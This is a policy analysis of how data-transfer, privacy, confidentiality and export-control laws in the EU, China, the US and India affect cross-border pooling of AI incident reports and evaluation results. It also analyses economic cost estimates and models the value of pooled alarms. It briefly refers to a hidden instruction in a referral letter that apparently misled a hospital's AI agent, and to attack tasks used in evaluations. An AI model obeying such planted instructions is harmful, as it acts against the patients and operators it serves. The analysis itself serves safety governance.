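Both citizens and models need protection. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo acknowledge that some countries fear foreign surveillance, but argue that a general ban is too broad because much of what security teams exchange has little to do with intelligence. They suggest exceptions for transfers that are necessary and proportionate. The trade evidence also gives restriction some support. ITIF reports that in the OECD and WTO model, abolishing data regulation everywhere also lowers global GDP, because people trust transactions less. By the same reasoning, a hospital might report more if it knew that foreign analysts had to protect its patients' files.

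Some governments have laws that control the transfer of data to foreign recipients. India's government can set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A US executive order restricts the flow of sensitive data to "countries of concern", according to Völkerrechtsblog. Either rule could apply to a safety record that contained the kind of data it covers and was sent to a foreign regulator.

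Someone could accept all of Thurnherr's argument for the selective view and still think that most localisation laws restrict the wrong records. Thurnherr judges each kind of information by the harm a leak could do, while a localisation law covers everything in a legal category. A privacy law could stop the hospital's logs from reaching an investigator who needs them, yet let the British institute's break-in tasks leave the country because they contain no personal data.

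### Four questions that divide the views

| Question | Finding that would favour fragmentation | Finding that would favour pooling | Finding that would favour selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the measured economic costs arise for safety records? | The costs come largely from legal advice, approvals and fear of fines, which even one report can involve | The costs come largely from duplicate servers and lost sales, which a short report does not cause | Rules that protect data raise trust enough to bring in more reports |
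| Do the laws reach safety records? | They cover de-identified reports, or their legal gateways are too slow or narrow to use | They cover only names and raw logs, or a gateway lets regulators exchange reports | They stop mainly the details that would do harm abroad |
| What happened to comparable pools? | Exchanges shrank or stopped after a restriction took effect | Pools kept working among countries with strict laws | Pools lasted because members withheld sensitive details or limited who could join |
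| Does some other obstacle matter more? | Willing partners with finished reports still cannot exchange them because of data laws | Reports are missing for lack of definitions, duties or protection for those who report, which governments can supply | Governments and developers would hold records back even without data laws, for fear of misuse or rivals |

The size of the economic estimates matters less here than where the costs come from. The OECD and WTO modelled hypothetical scenarios and did not precisely measure the effects of today's rules. A three-page incident report needs no data centre, but sending it abroad may require legal advice. A company can offset legal fees with the profit from a sale, but a hospital earns nothing by sending a report abroad, so even a small cost might deter it.

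Whether a law applies to a safety record depends on the country as well as the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three sets of rules for transferring personal data abroad. In the EU, the exporter must gather evidence that a transfer is safe. India allows transfers to any country its government has not restricted. It had restricted none at the time of writing, although stricter rules still apply in particular sectors. China requires exporters to follow official procedures and get separate consent from each person concerned. If the invented hospital were in China, it might need consent from every patient named in its logs before sending the logs abroad. De-identifying the logs could remove that duty, but only if no other rule covered the remaining data.

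Comparable pools provide only limited evidence. *Beyond Training* cites Vermeer's finding that earlier ways of governing nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template. The pools people study are also a biased sample, because exchanges that lawyers stopped at the planning stage may leave no record. Surviving pools can therefore show that exchange is possible under strict laws, but not how often the laws prevent it.

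Another obstacle is that many countries may have little to send. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with Chinese and Western contributors, assessed 24 countries from public information available by the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment could have missed confidential channels, and the report warns against using it to rank countries.

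Where reporting rules exist, they don't always produce comparable records. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents, but no workable sector-level definition of a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. South Korea's guidance for financial firms requires a report even when there is only concern that an incident may occur. India's guidelines for a national incident database instead try to encourage reports by removing the threat of a penalty.

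Contracts can also restrict the sharing of evaluation results, whether or not the results cross a border. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, negotiated separately with each developer, that determine what they may publish. If the contract in the invented evaluation barred the British institute from passing on its results, the institute could not add them to a shared pool even if every data localisation law were repealed.

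## What the economic estimates measure, and which parts apply to safety records

The OECD and WTO estimate that world GDP would fall by 4.5% if every country restricted its data flows. They based this estimate on a regression on trade data, a questionnaire that 85 businesses completed, and a model of the world economy. None of these includes safety records, so the estimate is relevant to such records only where the same costs and benefits would arise for a hospital or test institute sending one abroad.

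### How the OECD and WTO built their estimates

OECD/WTO first ran a gravity regression, a standard way to measure barriers to trade. Two countries tend to trade more if their economies are large, and less if trade between them is costly, for example because they are far apart. OECD/WTO controlled for such factors and used exports by sector for 2014 to 2018 to estimate how exports vary with a country's score on the OECD's Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index. The index runs from 0 (open) to 1 (closed) and covers many barriers to digital trade besides rules on data.

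For all sectors together, the coefficient on the index is about −9. A country that replaces safeguards with case-by-case approval of transfers moves up the index by 0.04. The regression therefore implies that its exports fall to e^(−9 × 0.04), or about 70%, of their former level relative to domestic sales. OECD/WTO then convert this effect into a percentage cost, much as economists convert a quota into an equivalent tariff:

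added trade cost = e^(−βΔ/θ) − 1

Here β is the coefficient, Δ is the change in the index, and θ is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to costs. The same 0.04 change in the index adds 23% to the cost of exporting some business services but less than 2% to the cost of exporting computers.

The regression's index gives open and pre-authorised safeguards the same score, so it can't show whether Thailand's approved tools cost a sender more than Malaysia's self-assessment. In the published coefficients, trade agreements, a shared border and a common language all appear to reduce trade, although gravity studies normally find the opposite. The equation also includes a term for crossing any border, but the published results list no coefficient for it. If the estimates omit that term, the index may be picking up part of the ordinary tendency to sell more at home than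 abroad, which would make data rules look costlier than they are.

The second step was an online questionnaire in May and June 2022. More than 400 people opened it, and 85 businesses in 32 economies completed it. On average, these businesses expected open safeguards to raise the cost of managing data by 9.5%, pre-authorised safeguards by 11% and a prohibition on transfers by 19.5%. They also expected safeguards to raise sales by 12.5% to 13.5%, because customers would trust businesses more.

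The questionnaire asked about localisation separately. Respondents thought a rule requiring a local copy would add 16% to data-management costs, and that adding a ban on transfers would raise them by about 55%. Most of the 55% seems to come from OECD/WTO's assumption that costs would rise by 500% for firms that would stop operating. About 8% of respondents said such rules would keep them out of some markets altogether, and those firms alone would account for about 40 of the 55 percentage points.

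In the third step, OECD/WTO put these numbers into the WTO's Global Trade Model. This is a general-equilibrium model, which simulates how prices, output and trade in all sectors adjust to one another. Data rules affect the simulated economy through three channels:

- **Trade costs.** Stricter transfer rules make exporting more expensive. The regression determines the size of this effect.
- **Trust.** Safeguards make customers willing to pay more. OECD/WTO multiply the regression's cost estimate by the ratio of sales gains to cost increases in the questionnaire.
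- **Data-management costs.** Localisation makes firms buy more storage and processing at home. The questionnaire alone determines the size of this effect.

### The main results and their limits

In the 4.5% scenario, every country requires officials to approve transfers case by case, and world exports fall by 8.5%. If every country adopted open or pre-authorised safeguards instead, world GDP would rise by 1.77%. Abolishing transfer rules everywhere would add 1.28% by lowering trade costs, but the loss of trust would turn this gain into a net loss of 0.91%. If the world split into rival blocs that restricted data transfers to each other, world GDP would fall by 0.94%.

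Localisation costs little unless it comes with a ban on transfers. One report estimates that world GDP would fall by about 0.5% if all countries imposed both in finance, telecommunications and information technology services. If they required only a local copy, the effect would be close to zero. The report's summary gives a loss of under 0.1%, but its results chapter gives a gain of 0.04%, because some countries with stricter rules today would relax them.

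The 85 businesses are a weak basis for global estimates. Japan supplied 25 of them, three-quarters were large, and around a third did not know what the rules would cost. OECD/WTO warn that firms handling personal data may also have been more likely to respond. The estimates for the trust channel depend on these firms' guesses about their future sales. In a February 2026 presentation, OECD/WTO called the work a "first stab" at studying costs and trust together and said it needed better measures of trust.

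The OECD/WTO model also leaves out the value gained by combining data, because it includes neither economies of scale nor network effects. This limit matters more for safety records, since that gain is largely why pooling them is worthwhile. OECD/WTO themselves explain that data can become more valuable when merged with other data, and give the example of shopping records linked to health records.

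### Other models and studies of actual laws

Older models included the costs of data rules but not the trust they might create. *The Costs of Data Localisation*, a study by van der Marel, Lee-Makiyama and Bauer for the think tank ECIPE, simulated laws that seven jurisdictions had recently proposed or enacted. The simulated losses ranged from 0.1% of GDP in India to 1.7% in Viet Nam. If localisation applied across the whole economy, the loss would reach 0.8% in India and 1.1% in the European Union.

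Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, show how firms responded to an actual change in the law. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of data from a global cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. Demirer and colleagues calculate that a 22% rise in the cost of data would have produced the same response. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data are a small part of what firms spend. The GDPR also governs how firms collect and use data, so these effects cannot be attributed to its transfer rules alone.

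*The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (Sun and Trefler, 2023), the AI study closest to the question, examined 35,575 mobile apps from 2015 to 2020 and used a language model to match each app with its developer's AI patents. It found that AI raised an app's number of foreign users more than tenfold, but that the effect was only about half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data. The 2025 version puts the increase at about threefold, according to *Discussant Comments on The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation* (Chen, 2025), but restrictions still remove about half of the effect.

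Transfer and localisation rules cause only part of that reduction. Sun and Trefler used two parts of the OECD index, one for these rules and one for other barriers, such as limits on downloads and advertising or a duty to have a local office. In their sample of 60 countries, going from no restrictions to the strictest ones lowers AI's effect by 0.56 log points, and transfer and localisation rules account for 0.12 of the 0.56. These rules alone would cut about 12% from the multiple by which AI raises foreign use, or about 28% among the 25 largest economies.

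Sun and Trefler compared countries by their index scores rather than following the effects of a single law, so other differences between the countries may explain some of the result. Their explanation is that an algorithm works less well in a country whose data its developer cannot obtain, and the same could still be true of a method for finding the causes of AI failures. The analogy is limited because tailoring an app to each user takes a constant supply of personal data, while a few reports without names may be enough to reveal a fault.

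Transfer rules also seem to affect where companies process data. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracked data-centre openings from 2010 to 2024 in 158 countries, 71 of which adopted transfer rules at least as strict as the GDPR's during that period. Across all countries, openings rose by about 21% after adoption, but the margin of error includes no effect. The result was clearer in countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers, where openings rose by a third. Openings of cryptocurrency-mining facilities, which personal-data laws do not cover, did not increase. This suggests the cause was not simply a general policy of attracting data centres.

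These results partly support the fragmentation view's claim that companies are building separate regional data systems. But a new data centre does not show that its users have stopped sending copies abroad. An incident report could still leave the country even if the logs it is based on stay on a local server.

### Which costs and benefits carry over

OECD/WTO add the three channels to their model one at a time, and the table gives the contribution of each as a percentage of world GDP.

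| If every country adopts | Trade costs | Trust | Data management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer rules | +1.28 | −2.19 | 0 | −0.91 |
| A local copy only | +0.01 | +0.13 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Local storage and transfer bans in three sectors | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.56 |
| Local storage and transfer bans in all sectors | −2.72 | −1.81 | −0.10 | −4.63 |

**Trade costs** apply in part to safety records. The model expresses these costs as a percentage of an export's value, which doesn't work for a safety record because it has no price. But someone must still find out which law applies, draft a contract or apply for approval. Respondents to the questionnaire said legal compliance was their largest cost from data rules. OECD/WTO treats about half of the cost of complying with transfer rules as fixed, meaning it does not depend on how much a firm sends.

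Fixed costs are higher per record for organisations that send few records. If legal advice on a transfer to the United States costs €10,000, a retailer that sends a million customer records pays one cent for each, while the German hospital in the invented case pays the full €10,000 to send one set of logs.

In the OECD/WTO model, only the most productive firms earn enough abroad to cover such fixed costs, and the others sell only at home. A pool of safety records could be skewed in the same way. Large developers with legal departments would contribute while small hospitals and software firms stayed out, so the pool would under-represent the failures that small users encounter. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes from several studies of the GDPR that the overall costs were modest, with technology firms' profits down by 2.1%, but that small firms bore a disproportionate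 share.

Businesses may also be more willing than hospitals to keep sending data abroad under transfer rules, because hospitals earn nothing by reporting. About 65% of the questionnaire's respondents had responded to the rules by strengthening their compliance work, and only about one in ten had limited their services, left a market or changed their business significantly.

About 70% of respondents also said that it would be costly to separate their data by type or country of origin. OECD/WTO infer that privacy rules may therefore hold back non-personal data as well. The hospital's logs would pose the same problem because they record diagnoses and technical details on the same lines.

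A percentage of sales is also a poor measure of the harm from delay. An exporter that waits three months for approval loses three months of sales but can then start selling. If a report about a faulty model update takes three months to reach a clinic in France, the clinic may already have had the same failure.

Trust probably matters for safety records too, since protection abroad might bring in more reports, but no one can estimate the size of this effect from the trade studies. The questionnaire asked firms about sales, which doesn't indicate how many more reports a hospital would file.

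Evidence on how people reacted to the GDPR is mixed. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* covers 27,745 pairs of countries over 26 months and finds that apps from outside the EU gained places in EU charts while European apps lost them. The GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer is, and the paper argues that this reassured users about foreign apps. The shift was larger for free apps, for apps that need more data, and in countries where people worry most about privacy, which supports this explanation. The paper also checks whether compliance costs had made European apps worse, but finds that these apps did no worse outside the EU.

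Other figures count against a general rise in trust. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and found that weekly visits were about 5% lower three months after the law took effect and 10% lower after 18 months. Nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits, however. Both findings can be true, because people could use websites less overall and still become more willing to choose a foreign app.

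If users did trust foreign apps more, it was because their data was protected wherever it went. Keeping data at home does not seem to have the same effect. Only 15% of the businesses in the questionnaire saw any sales benefit from localisation, and OECD/WTO identify no trust benefit from it. Likewise, a rule that a copy must stay in Germany would do little to reassure the hospital about readers abroad.

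**Data-management costs** hardly apply to safety records. Even if every country banned transfers and required local storage in all sectors, these costs would account for only 0.10 percentage points of the estimated 4.63% loss. Keeping a second copy of a short incident report also costs almost nothing. Costs would be higher for large sets of logs or test transcripts that must not leave the country, because a foreign investigator would have to travel there or use secure computers there, and pay for the work twice if a second country had the same rule.

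The ranking of the scenarios may therefore hold for safety records even though the percentages do not. A rule requiring a local copy should do little harm to trade or the sharing of safety records, while case-by-case approval should hinder both. Safeguards that apply abroad might increase the supply of records.

### What GDP misses: the value of a pooled alarm

A worked example shows a loss that no GDP estimate would capture. Suppose that a fault in a widely used model produces five reports a year worldwide on average, spread evenly over five countries. One report might look like a local mistake, so the authorities raise an alarm only when they have three in the same year. If reports arrive independently of one another, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. With an average of λ reports a year, the probability of at least three is:

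1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

A pool of all five countries has λ = 5 and a 0.88 probability of raising the alarm, compared with λ = 1 and a probability of only 0.08 for a single country. If the five work separately, the probability that at least one raises the alarm is 0.34. If one country leaves the pool, λ falls to 4 and the pool's probability to 0.76. If the authorities keep counting from one year to the next, the five-country pool receives its third report after about seven months on average, and a single country after three years.

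A country could make up for having few reports by raising the alarm after just one. It would then catch the fault in a given year with a probability of 0.63, which is still lower than the pool's, and it would raise more false alarms. If an unrelated type of user error led to one report a year worldwide, the country would raise a false alarm about it with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the pool with its threshold of three.

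GDP does not measure the benefit of sharing incident reports. The reports have no price, and a warning that prevents a failure creates no transaction to count. If the warning comes too late, GDP includes what hospitals pay for repairs.

The even spread is unrealistic because hospitals everywhere can report what an AI agent did, but frontier developers, which know what changed in a model, are in few countries. Suppose instead that one country produces three of the five yearly reports on average, and the other four countries produce half a report each.

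| Who counts the reports | Probability of an alarm, even spread | Probability of an alarm, uneven spread |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries together | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The largest source alone | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| One of the other four alone | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| At least one of the five, each working alone | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| A pool without one of the smaller sources | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| A pool without the largest source | 0.76 | 0.32 |

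When records are spread unevenly across countries, the effect of a restriction depends on which country imposes it. Losing a small source barely changes the pool's chance of an alarm, but losing the largest one lowers it from 0.88 to 0.32. The voluntary pilot that Singapore proposed could lack its largest source if the United States, where most frontier developers are based, stayed out.

The benefits are uneven too. Joining the pool raises a small source's chance of an alarm from almost zero to 0.88, while the largest source starts at 0.58 and so has less to gain. *Cross-Border Data Flows* (2026) finds a similar pattern in its model of the world economy, where the countries furthest behind in data gain most when commercial data move freely. The country whose reports matter most to the pool may therefore have the weakest reason to share them.

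Trade can adapt to a missing partner more easily than safety records can. In the OECD/WTO model, when the world is divided into blocs, countries trade more within their own bloc, which makes up for part of the loss. Reports of the same fault can also replace one another if the aim is only to count three of them. But if only the American developer knows what its update changed, more European reports can't replace its explanation.

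Duplicate reports make the pool less reliable than the table suggests. In the invented hospital case, the hospital and the German software firm might both report the same failure. If every event produced two reports, five reports a year would represent an average of two and a half events. Counting reports would then trigger the alarm with a probability of 0.71, and in about a quarter of all years the alarm would be based on only two events. Merging the duplicates and requiring three separate events would lower the probability to 0.46.

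Duplicates are a problem in existing databases. The OECD's monitor, for example, has two entries for the Hugging Face breach. To tell whether two reports describe the same event, the pool's staff would compare the hospital's name, the date and perhaps the patients concerned. De-identification removes most of these details, so it would make reports easier to send abroad but harder to count correctly.

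## Which laws stop a safety record at the border

A pool of incident reports can lose most of its value if the law in one large source's country stops that source's records from leaving. Whether a record may leave depends on what each field contains and who will receive the record. Suppose hospitals in Germany, China, the United States and India all experience the failure in the invented case, and an evaluator in each country holds a test result like the British institute's.

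Safety records could go abroad by three routes. A hospital, software firm or developer could send a record directly to a foreign regulator. A regulator that holds the record could pass it to a foreign regulator. Or a company or evaluator could contribute it to an international pool. Sending the same field of a record may be lawful by one route and unlawful by another.

Secrecy laws and export controls apply alongside localisation and privacy laws, and would still bind the sender if every country repealed its localisation laws. Secrecy laws protect business and state secrets, and export controls restrict technical information that could help a foreign military or an attacker.

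### How personal data may leave the EU

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data only. It lets the German hospital tell anyone abroad when the fault began, which model version caused it, what the agent did and how the firm repaired it, as long as nobody could reasonably work out who the patients were. Replacing names with codes helps but may not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded records are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot link the codes to people. They remain personal data for the hospital because it can link them.

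The logs contain names and diagnoses, so the transfer rules apply to them in full. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes two steps in its *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018). The hospital first needs a legal basis for disclosing the data to anyone, even within Germany. It must then satisfy the GDPR's chapter on transfers. It should look for an adequacy decision, then for safeguards, and use an exception only if it finds neither.

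An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further permission. Britain has one, which the Commission renewed in December 2025. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have certified that they follow the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy rules. The German software firm could rely on this decision to send the logs to a certified American developer, which might need them to find the cause, but not to send them to a US government agency.

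Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contract clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data and gives the people concerned a right to enforce that promise. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for transferring data without them. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Uber argued that it needed no transfer tool because its European and American companies were jointly responsible for the data, but the regulator disagreed. A hospital could sign such clauses with the operator of a pool, but a foreign regulator is less likely to sign because the clauses would expose it to claims in European courts.

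The European Union lets public authorities transfer personal data under a legally binding agreement between them, without specific approval from a privacy regulator. Authorities that cannot sign a binding agreement may use an administrative arrangement instead, but a privacy regulator must then authorise it, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. The French and American audit regulators used an administrative arrangement. The Board gave its opinion on it in February 2021, according to *Administrative arrangement*, the Board's register of such cases. In 2019 securities regulators drew up a single arrangement that many European and foreign authorities could join, which is closer to what a pool of AI regulators would need.

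### Why the GDPR's exceptions rarely help

The GDPR also permits transfers that are "necessary for important reasons of public interest", but only if EU law or the law of the sender's country recognises that interest (European Union, 2016). An AI failure that endangers patients seems to fit the quoted phrase, but an American regulator's need for the logs would not be enough. The European Data Protection Board treats an international agreement that provides for cooperation as a sign of such an interest, if the EU or the member state is a party to it. The Paris Declaration is probably too loose to count, because its signatories promised little about incidents. The AI Act's clause on exchanges with foreign regulators would be a stronger argument.

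The GDPR's preamble gives examples of exchanges that can qualify for the exception, including those between tax, competition and financial authorities, and those between health services tracing contagious disease. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention AI regulators. Private organisations may also use the exception, so the hospital would not need an authority to send the logs on its behalf.

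The Board also limits the exception to specific situations, which matters more for a pool. Senders may not use it for large-scale and systematic transfers, and anyone who sends data in the ordinary course of business should set up safeguards. The hospital could perhaps send one set of logs in an urgent case, but not a monthly batch. For exceptions that cover only occasional transfers, the Board says that direct access to a database usually does not qualify, and a pool relies on that kind of access.

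Other exceptions fit particular cases:

- **Consent.** Each patient must agree to the specific transfer after learning its risks, and can withdraw later. Authorities exercising public powers cannot use this exception.
- **Legal claims.** A company may send data that it needs to defend itself in a formal foreign procedure, including one before a regulator. It may not do so merely to win the regulator's goodwill.
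- **Vital interests.** This covers emergencies in which the person cannot consent. It excludes general medical research, so it would hardly cover a study of AI failures.
- **Compelling interests of the sender.** As a last resort, a company may make a one-off transfer concerning few people, if it adds safeguards and informs its privacy regulator. The Board mentions protecting an organisation's systems from serious immediate harm.

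The German firm could therefore use the last exception to send a few log lines to a foreign security team during an attack, and the exception for legal claims to contest a foreign fine. But neither exception would apply if it only wanted to help a foreign regulator learn from the failure.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign regulator's order to hand over a firm's logs does not by itself justify transferring them. Where a legal assistance treaty exists, the European Data Protection Board advises that companies should generally refuse direct requests and refer the authority to the treaty.

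Article 44 of the GDPR, reproduced in a University of Groningen textbook, applies the conditions for a first transfer to onward transfers as well. If the hospital sent its logs to a pool in Britain, the pool's operator could not freely forward them to every other member.

### What EU authorities may pass on under the AI Act

Once a German regulator or the AI Office holds a record, confidentiality rules also apply. *Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act binds the Commission, national regulators and others who help to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security. The developer's explanation of what its update changed would probably be a trade secret. The developer could still disclose it, because the article covers information that officials obtain through their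 work.

Paragraph 5 allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". They may do so only where necessary, and only with countries with which they have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also respect international and trade agreements.

The range of permitted recipients is narrow. The British institute tests models but does not regulate them, so it may not qualify. A pool run by the OECD would not be an authority of a third country. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, uses broader wording. Its *Article 63 Confidentiality* permits exchanges of sensitive information with "relevant authorities" abroad, which could include a cybersecurity agency without regulatory powers.

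Paragraph 4 helps with less sensitive fields. It preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A German regulator could use such powers to warn foreign clinics about the faulty version and describe the remedy. But the paragraph creates no new powers, so it is a weak basis for attaching the developer's confidential explanation.

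A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for not distinguishing public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can reveal a secret to competitors, while a regulator must legally keep it confidential. The criticism is fair for the general duty of confidentiality, but paragraph 5 covers confidential exchanges with foreign regulators separately.

Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The operators of a pool would want to keep records for years, so they might have to receive their copy before the regulator deletes the original. If the failed system had belonged to border police rather than a hospital, officials would have to consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing anything that could jeopardise security.

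The AI Act, including Article 78, leaves the GDPR unaffected. A German regulator that wanted to send the full hospital report to an American counterpart would therefore need a confidentiality arrangement for the cause and a GDPR safeguard for the logs, although one agreement could contain both.

### China's export reviews and its ban on helping foreign authorities

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information. The Data Security Law makes no exception for harmless data, so a Chinese hospital would need approval to give a foreign enforcement body even the date of a fault in an AI system.

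Neither law defines "law-enforcement body". A cautious company would assume the term includes regulators that can investigate and fine. That would cover the EU's AI Office, but probably not the British institute.

A Chinese developer that sold a highly capable model in Europe would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office within days, but might have to wait for approval in China before sending the evidence. It could reduce this problem by keeping the records of its European business on European servers, because the approval rule covers only data stored in China.

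Chinese authorities may respond to foreign requests under a treaty, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Regulators can therefore exchange records, but without a treaty the exchange depends on the Chinese government's willingness.

A pool with no enforcement powers probably falls outside the ban. Whether the Chinese hospital could contribute would then depend on what the record contains. Under rules that China relaxed in March 2024, a hospital that exports health data on fewer than 10,000 people in a year can either sign a standard contract with the recipient and file it with the provincial regulator, or obtain a certificate. For 10,000 people or more, it needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which nominally takes 45 working days from acceptance of the application. A hospital that officials have classified as critical infrastructure normally needs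 the assessment for any number of patients. Emergencies in which someone's life, health or property is at risk are exempt, but misdirected appointment letters are unlikely to qualify.

Exporting "important data" always requires a security assessment. The term means data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked or someone tampered with it. Since 2024, a company has had to treat data as important for export purposes only if officials have told it to or published a notice saying so. The hospital could therefore probably send its description of the failure abroad without a review once the description contained no personal information, but a detailed account of weaknesses in a model that controls a power grid might need a review.

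Such differences in meaning make agreements between countries harder to write. In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) compare rules in China, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, and point out that "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. A foreign evaluator might consider a test result ordinary research while a Chinese official considers it important data.

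China's secrecy and export-control laws apply on top of these reviews, as does a separate rule on software vulnerabilities. That rule bars people who find an unpublished flaw from sending details of it abroad to anyone but the product's maker.

### The American rule on bulk data

The United States has no general restriction on sending personal data abroad. Its health-privacy rules limit what a hospital may disclose to anyone, at home or abroad. They do allow a hospital to disclose patient data to a foreign government agency when a US public health authority working with that agency directs the hospital to do so.

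The main transfer restriction is a national-security measure, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It has been fully in effect since October 2025 (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, *Act before the notice arrives*, 2026). It restricts transfers to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based in those countries or at least half owned from them, their foreign employees, and most people living there.

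The GDPR applies to data on even one identifiable patient, but not to data that identify nobody. The US Department of Justice's regulation, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, applies to health data once they cover 10,000 Americans within 12 months, even if the names are removed. It excludes data that do not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so it does not cover the model version, the cause or the British institute's break-in tasks.

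The rule also covers only the sale or licensing of data, similar commercial transactions, and agreements with suppliers, employees or investors. In one of the Department's examples, an American researcher shares genetic data with a co-author in a listed country for free, which does not count as a data sale. An American hospital that sent logs on 400 patients to a Chinese regulator free of charge would fall outside the rule both because the number of patients is small and because it received no payment.

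A pool could break the rule even if none of its contributors did. Suppose an American non-profit collects logs on 300 patients from each of 34 hospitals. No hospital comes near the threshold, but the non-profit now holds data on 10,200 people, which exceeds it. If it charged a Chinese institute a membership fee for access, it would be making a prohibited sale, even if it had removed every name. The Department gives nearly the same example, in which a database owner sells annual memberships. The non-profit could avoid the problem by leaving out patient-level data. If it sold access to a member in an unlisted country such as Germany, it would have to forbid that member by contract from reselling the data to a listed country.

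The rule's exemptions favour governments. It exempts official business of the US government and transactions under an agreement with it, which would cover most exchanges between American and foreign regulators. It also exempts transfers required or authorised by an international agreement to which the United States belongs. The Department lists agreements on aviation and world health, among others, and the list is open-ended because the rule defines "including" as "including but not limited to". A binding agreement on AI incidents could therefore qualify without a change to the rule.

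A narrower exemption covers de-identified safety data on medical products already in use, if the data are needed to support or maintain authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration. It could help the maker of a diagnostic device that contains AI, but not a hospital that uses an AI agent to book appointments.

Penalties might make senders more cautious than the rule requires. A civil fine can reach the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. Anderson and colleagues also describe private lawsuits that base claims under a wiretapping law on alleged breaches of the rule. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one of these lawsuits proceed. These cases concern companies accused of passing on users' communications, which is very different from safety reporting, but a hospital's lawyer may still prefer not to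 send a record that might breach the rule.

### Export controls on technical information

Export controls might stop the British institute from sending its break-in tasks abroad, though data laws do little to prevent it. The US Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use particular goods or software. Emailing controlled technology abroad counts as an export, and so does showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The controls still apply to American information after it leaves the country. If the British institute passed the American developer's technical details to a third country, it might need a US licence as well as a British one. Völkerrechtsblog notes that companies now write export-control clauses into their contracts, which can bind a partner abroad to the same limits.

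Most information about ordinary commercial software can go to most countries without an export licence. Stricter controls cover technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences in order to extract data or change how a program runs. Practice tasks with working attack code might include such technology, but a model's score on those tasks does not. The United States, Britain, India and most EU members agreed on this control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export control lists. China is not a member and has its own controls.

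The intrusion-software control has its own exemption for technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber incident. The hospital could therefore send the American developer the hidden instruction from the referral letter, even if officials regarded it as intrusion technology, which is doubtful. The exemption is less likely to cover a pool that collects attacks to study them, because the pool may not be responsible for fixing anything. American exporters can use a further licence exception for many recipients, but generally not for those in China.

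In January 2025 the US Commerce Department also introduced a control on the weights of the most capable unpublished models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. The control would have had little effect on sharing evaluation results, because results do not contain the model's weights. It would have affected evaluators who wanted to let a foreign partner repeat a test on a copy of the model.

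US export controls mostly exempt information that is already public. The institute could therefore lawfully share a published attack method with anyone, but might need a licence to show an unpublished one to a trusted foreign evaluator. The public repository in the Paris Declaration would raise few export problems. A confidential pool would raise more, even though it is the safer place for attack methods.

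Secrecy laws also restrict regulators. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. A US agency would therefore need the developer's consent, or a law that permits disclosure, before it could send the developer's account of its update to Berlin.

### India's rules on logs and foreign states

India has a localisation rule for computer system logs, the field of the hospital report that an investigator would most want. Since 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organisations to keep these logs in India for 180 days, though its guidance accepts storage abroad if the organisation can produce them on request. A hospital in Delhi could therefore send a copy to a foreign investigator without breaking this rule. If the agent had failed at a payment company instead, the central bank's order to store payment data only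 in India would have been a much greater obstacle.

India's privacy rules from 2011 allow a company to send medical records abroad if the recipient ensures the same level of protection and either the patient has consented or a contract with the patient requires the transfer. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will replace these rules, and its main duties start in May 2027 under the timetable the government published in November 2025. Personal data may then go to any country the government has not restricted, but the government can order large data holders it has designated to keep specified personal data in India.

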